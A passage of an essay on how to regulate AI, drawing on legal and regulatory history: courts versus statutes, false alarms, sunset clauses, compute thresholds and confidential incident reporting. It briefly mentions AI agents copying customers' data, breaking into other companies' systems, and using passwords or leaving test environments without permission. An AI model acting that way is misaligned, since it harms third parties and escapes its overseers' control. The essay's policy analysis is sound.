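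Matching AI to one of these precedents is difficult because the same system can fit several. Lawmakers might need nuclear-style controls on the chips used to train a frontier model, but different rules for the finished model, which people can copy almost as easily as encryption software. Vermeer also chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them, so the comparison could omit a less famous technology that resembles AI more closely.

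### Should lawmakers leave AI to the courts?

Some scholars think the best way to avoid repeating old mistakes is to write fewer laws about particular technologies. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that people have responded to inventions since the printing press with wonder, then fear, then legislation. Legislators can't know enough to write good detailed rules, big companies influence what they write, and agencies find the rules hard to update. Dickinson would mostly rely on general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which judges can apply to new facts. One example is a Mississippi age-verification law for social media, which led Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, to stop operating in the state.

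*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) applies the argument to AI. If an autonomous system injures someone, courts can already ask whether its design was defective, whether the maker gave adequate warnings and whether the user was careless. But a bad statute can last for decades and affect people far from where it was passed. California's 1975 fire-safety rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants that may be toxic. The state did not replace the rule's test until 2013.

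General law works best when victims know that someone has harmed them and can prove who did it. The customers whose details the shop's agent copied don't know that they were harmed or by whom. Many cases, like Garcia's, also end in a settlement that leaves the legal question open. And courts usually act after the damage is done, sometimes very late. Clarence Borel, an American insulation worker, began handling asbestos in 1936. A federal appeals court upheld the landmark verdict against the manufacturers in 1973, three years after asbestos had killed him. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake. Their answer is reasonable for disputes over defamation but poor for a disease that takes decades to appear.

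Statutes are also easier to change than Dickinson and Frazier suggest, at least when an industry objects to them. After companies pressed for changes, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems and Colorado cut back its law on algorithmic discrimination. But the age limit of 13 in the American children's privacy law, which one of its sponsors thought too low, has lasted since 1998. This pattern fits Dickinson's point about the influence of big companies, but it suggests that weak rules may be more likely to last than strict ones.

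Early rules do not always drive an industry away. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban research that combined DNA from different organisms unless a local board could agree on safety rules. Scientists explained their work at public meetings, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge still became a leading centre of biotechnology, though having Harvard and MIT there must have helped.

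As a compromise, Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recommends regulating a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, saying that governments regulated the railways' prices and worker safety rather than their tracks and switches. But Congress did regulate railway equipment in 1893, when it required automatic couplers and better brakes because workers were being crushed while joining carriages by hand. To regulate effects, lawmakers also have to know which ones to expect. Brookings listed monopoly and lost jobs among AI's main effects and dismissed fears of thinking machines, so a law based on its list would have missed agents that break into other companies' systems.

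### Is acting too late the more common mistake?

The strongest evidence against restraint comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), its second large collection of case studies. Most of the cases involve hazards that governments ignored despite early warnings, such as lead in petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and second-hand tobacco smoke. The agency concludes that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the companies responsible were often slow or obstructive. It recommends long-term monitoring, looking for gaps in scientific knowledge, and avoiding "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

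Critics of precaution say that such collections leave out false alarms. For its first volume, published in 2001, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none it considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted only four: the swine flu programme, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 concerned real risks, and in another third the evidence was unsettled. In many of the rest, no government had imposed any rule.

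The number is so low partly because the definition is strict. A case counts as a false alarm only if scientists became at least 67% confident that the suspected risk did not exist, so a rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk does not count. Neither would Germany's decision to close its reactors before its coal plants, however many people died from the extra air pollution. Hansen and Tickner's finding is a good reply to people who say that regulators constantly invent dangers, but we can learn little from it about overcorrection.

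Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but the two collections can't establish that because neither is a random sample of decisions. Critics of regulation supplied most of the 88 cases, and the agency's editors and advisers chose the hazards that governments had ignored.

A rule prompted by a false alarm can still have been reasonable when it was made. When the United States required a warning label on products containing saccharin in 1977, researchers had found that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and nobody could have known that the mechanism would prove irrelevant to people. A mistaken label would also do much less harm than a mistaken ban, which the Food and Drug Administration had proposed. Congress blocked the ban temporarily while scientists did more research, extended the delay several times, and dropped the label in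 2000.

### Do expiry dates and reviews work?

The saccharin case shows how legislators can write a law that allows for their own mistakes. If they must regulate AI, Dickinson and Frazier want them to use three provisions that do this. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays the law until certain conditions are met, for example until the agency has enough experts to enforce it. A scheduled review requires somebody to check whether the law has reduced the harm and whether it has had unintended effects. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will use these provisions, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

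A sunset clause can remove good laws as well as bad ones. Suppose a legislature passes 60 good laws and 40 bad ones, all with sunset clauses, and later renews 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Twelve good laws and 24 bad ones would expire. Without the clauses, the legislature might have repealed four of the bad ones anyway, so the clauses remove 20 more bad laws but also 12 good ones. That is worthwhile only if losing a good law does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as keeping a bad one, which may be true of a rule about how often a chatbot must remind users that it isn't human, but probably not of a rule that prevents catastrophes.

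Experience suggests that expiry dates force legislators to make a decision but don't ensure that they base it on evidence. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, but according to a study for the Justice Department that year, it was still too early, after ten years, to judge the ban's effect on gun crime.

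The record of scheduled reviews is also mixed. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined how nine federal agencies had reviewed their existing rules and found that voluntary reviews led to changes more often than those required by law. Agencies presumably chose rules they already suspected were faulty, so the difference doesn't prove that required reviews are useless. But a required review can easily become a formality. A legislature can make this less likely by stating beforehand what data the agency must collect and what result would require a change.

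Some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. Dickinson and Frazier criticise laws that apply above a fixed amount of computing power, because many more models will eventually pass the threshold. If developers quadruple the computing power they use every year, a company that now uses a tenth as much as the leader will reach the leader's present level in about 20 months. More efficient training can cause the opposite problem, by keeping a dangerous model below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. In California, a state department will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European method is faster, but it makes it easier for officials to weaken the law without much public debate.

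None of these devices will help if nobody learns about the harm. Aviation has a good model for this, adopted after a preventable disaster. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain, but their company warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

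A similar system for AI would accept reports of any agent that used a password or left its test environment without permission, even if it did no damage. The number of reports would be a poor measure of how common such behaviour is, because it would depend on how willing people were to report it. Protection from punishment is easier to justify for a pilot who made an honest mistake than for a company that released an unsafe product. Lawmakers could offer this protection to the engineers who send in the reports and still hold their employers liable.
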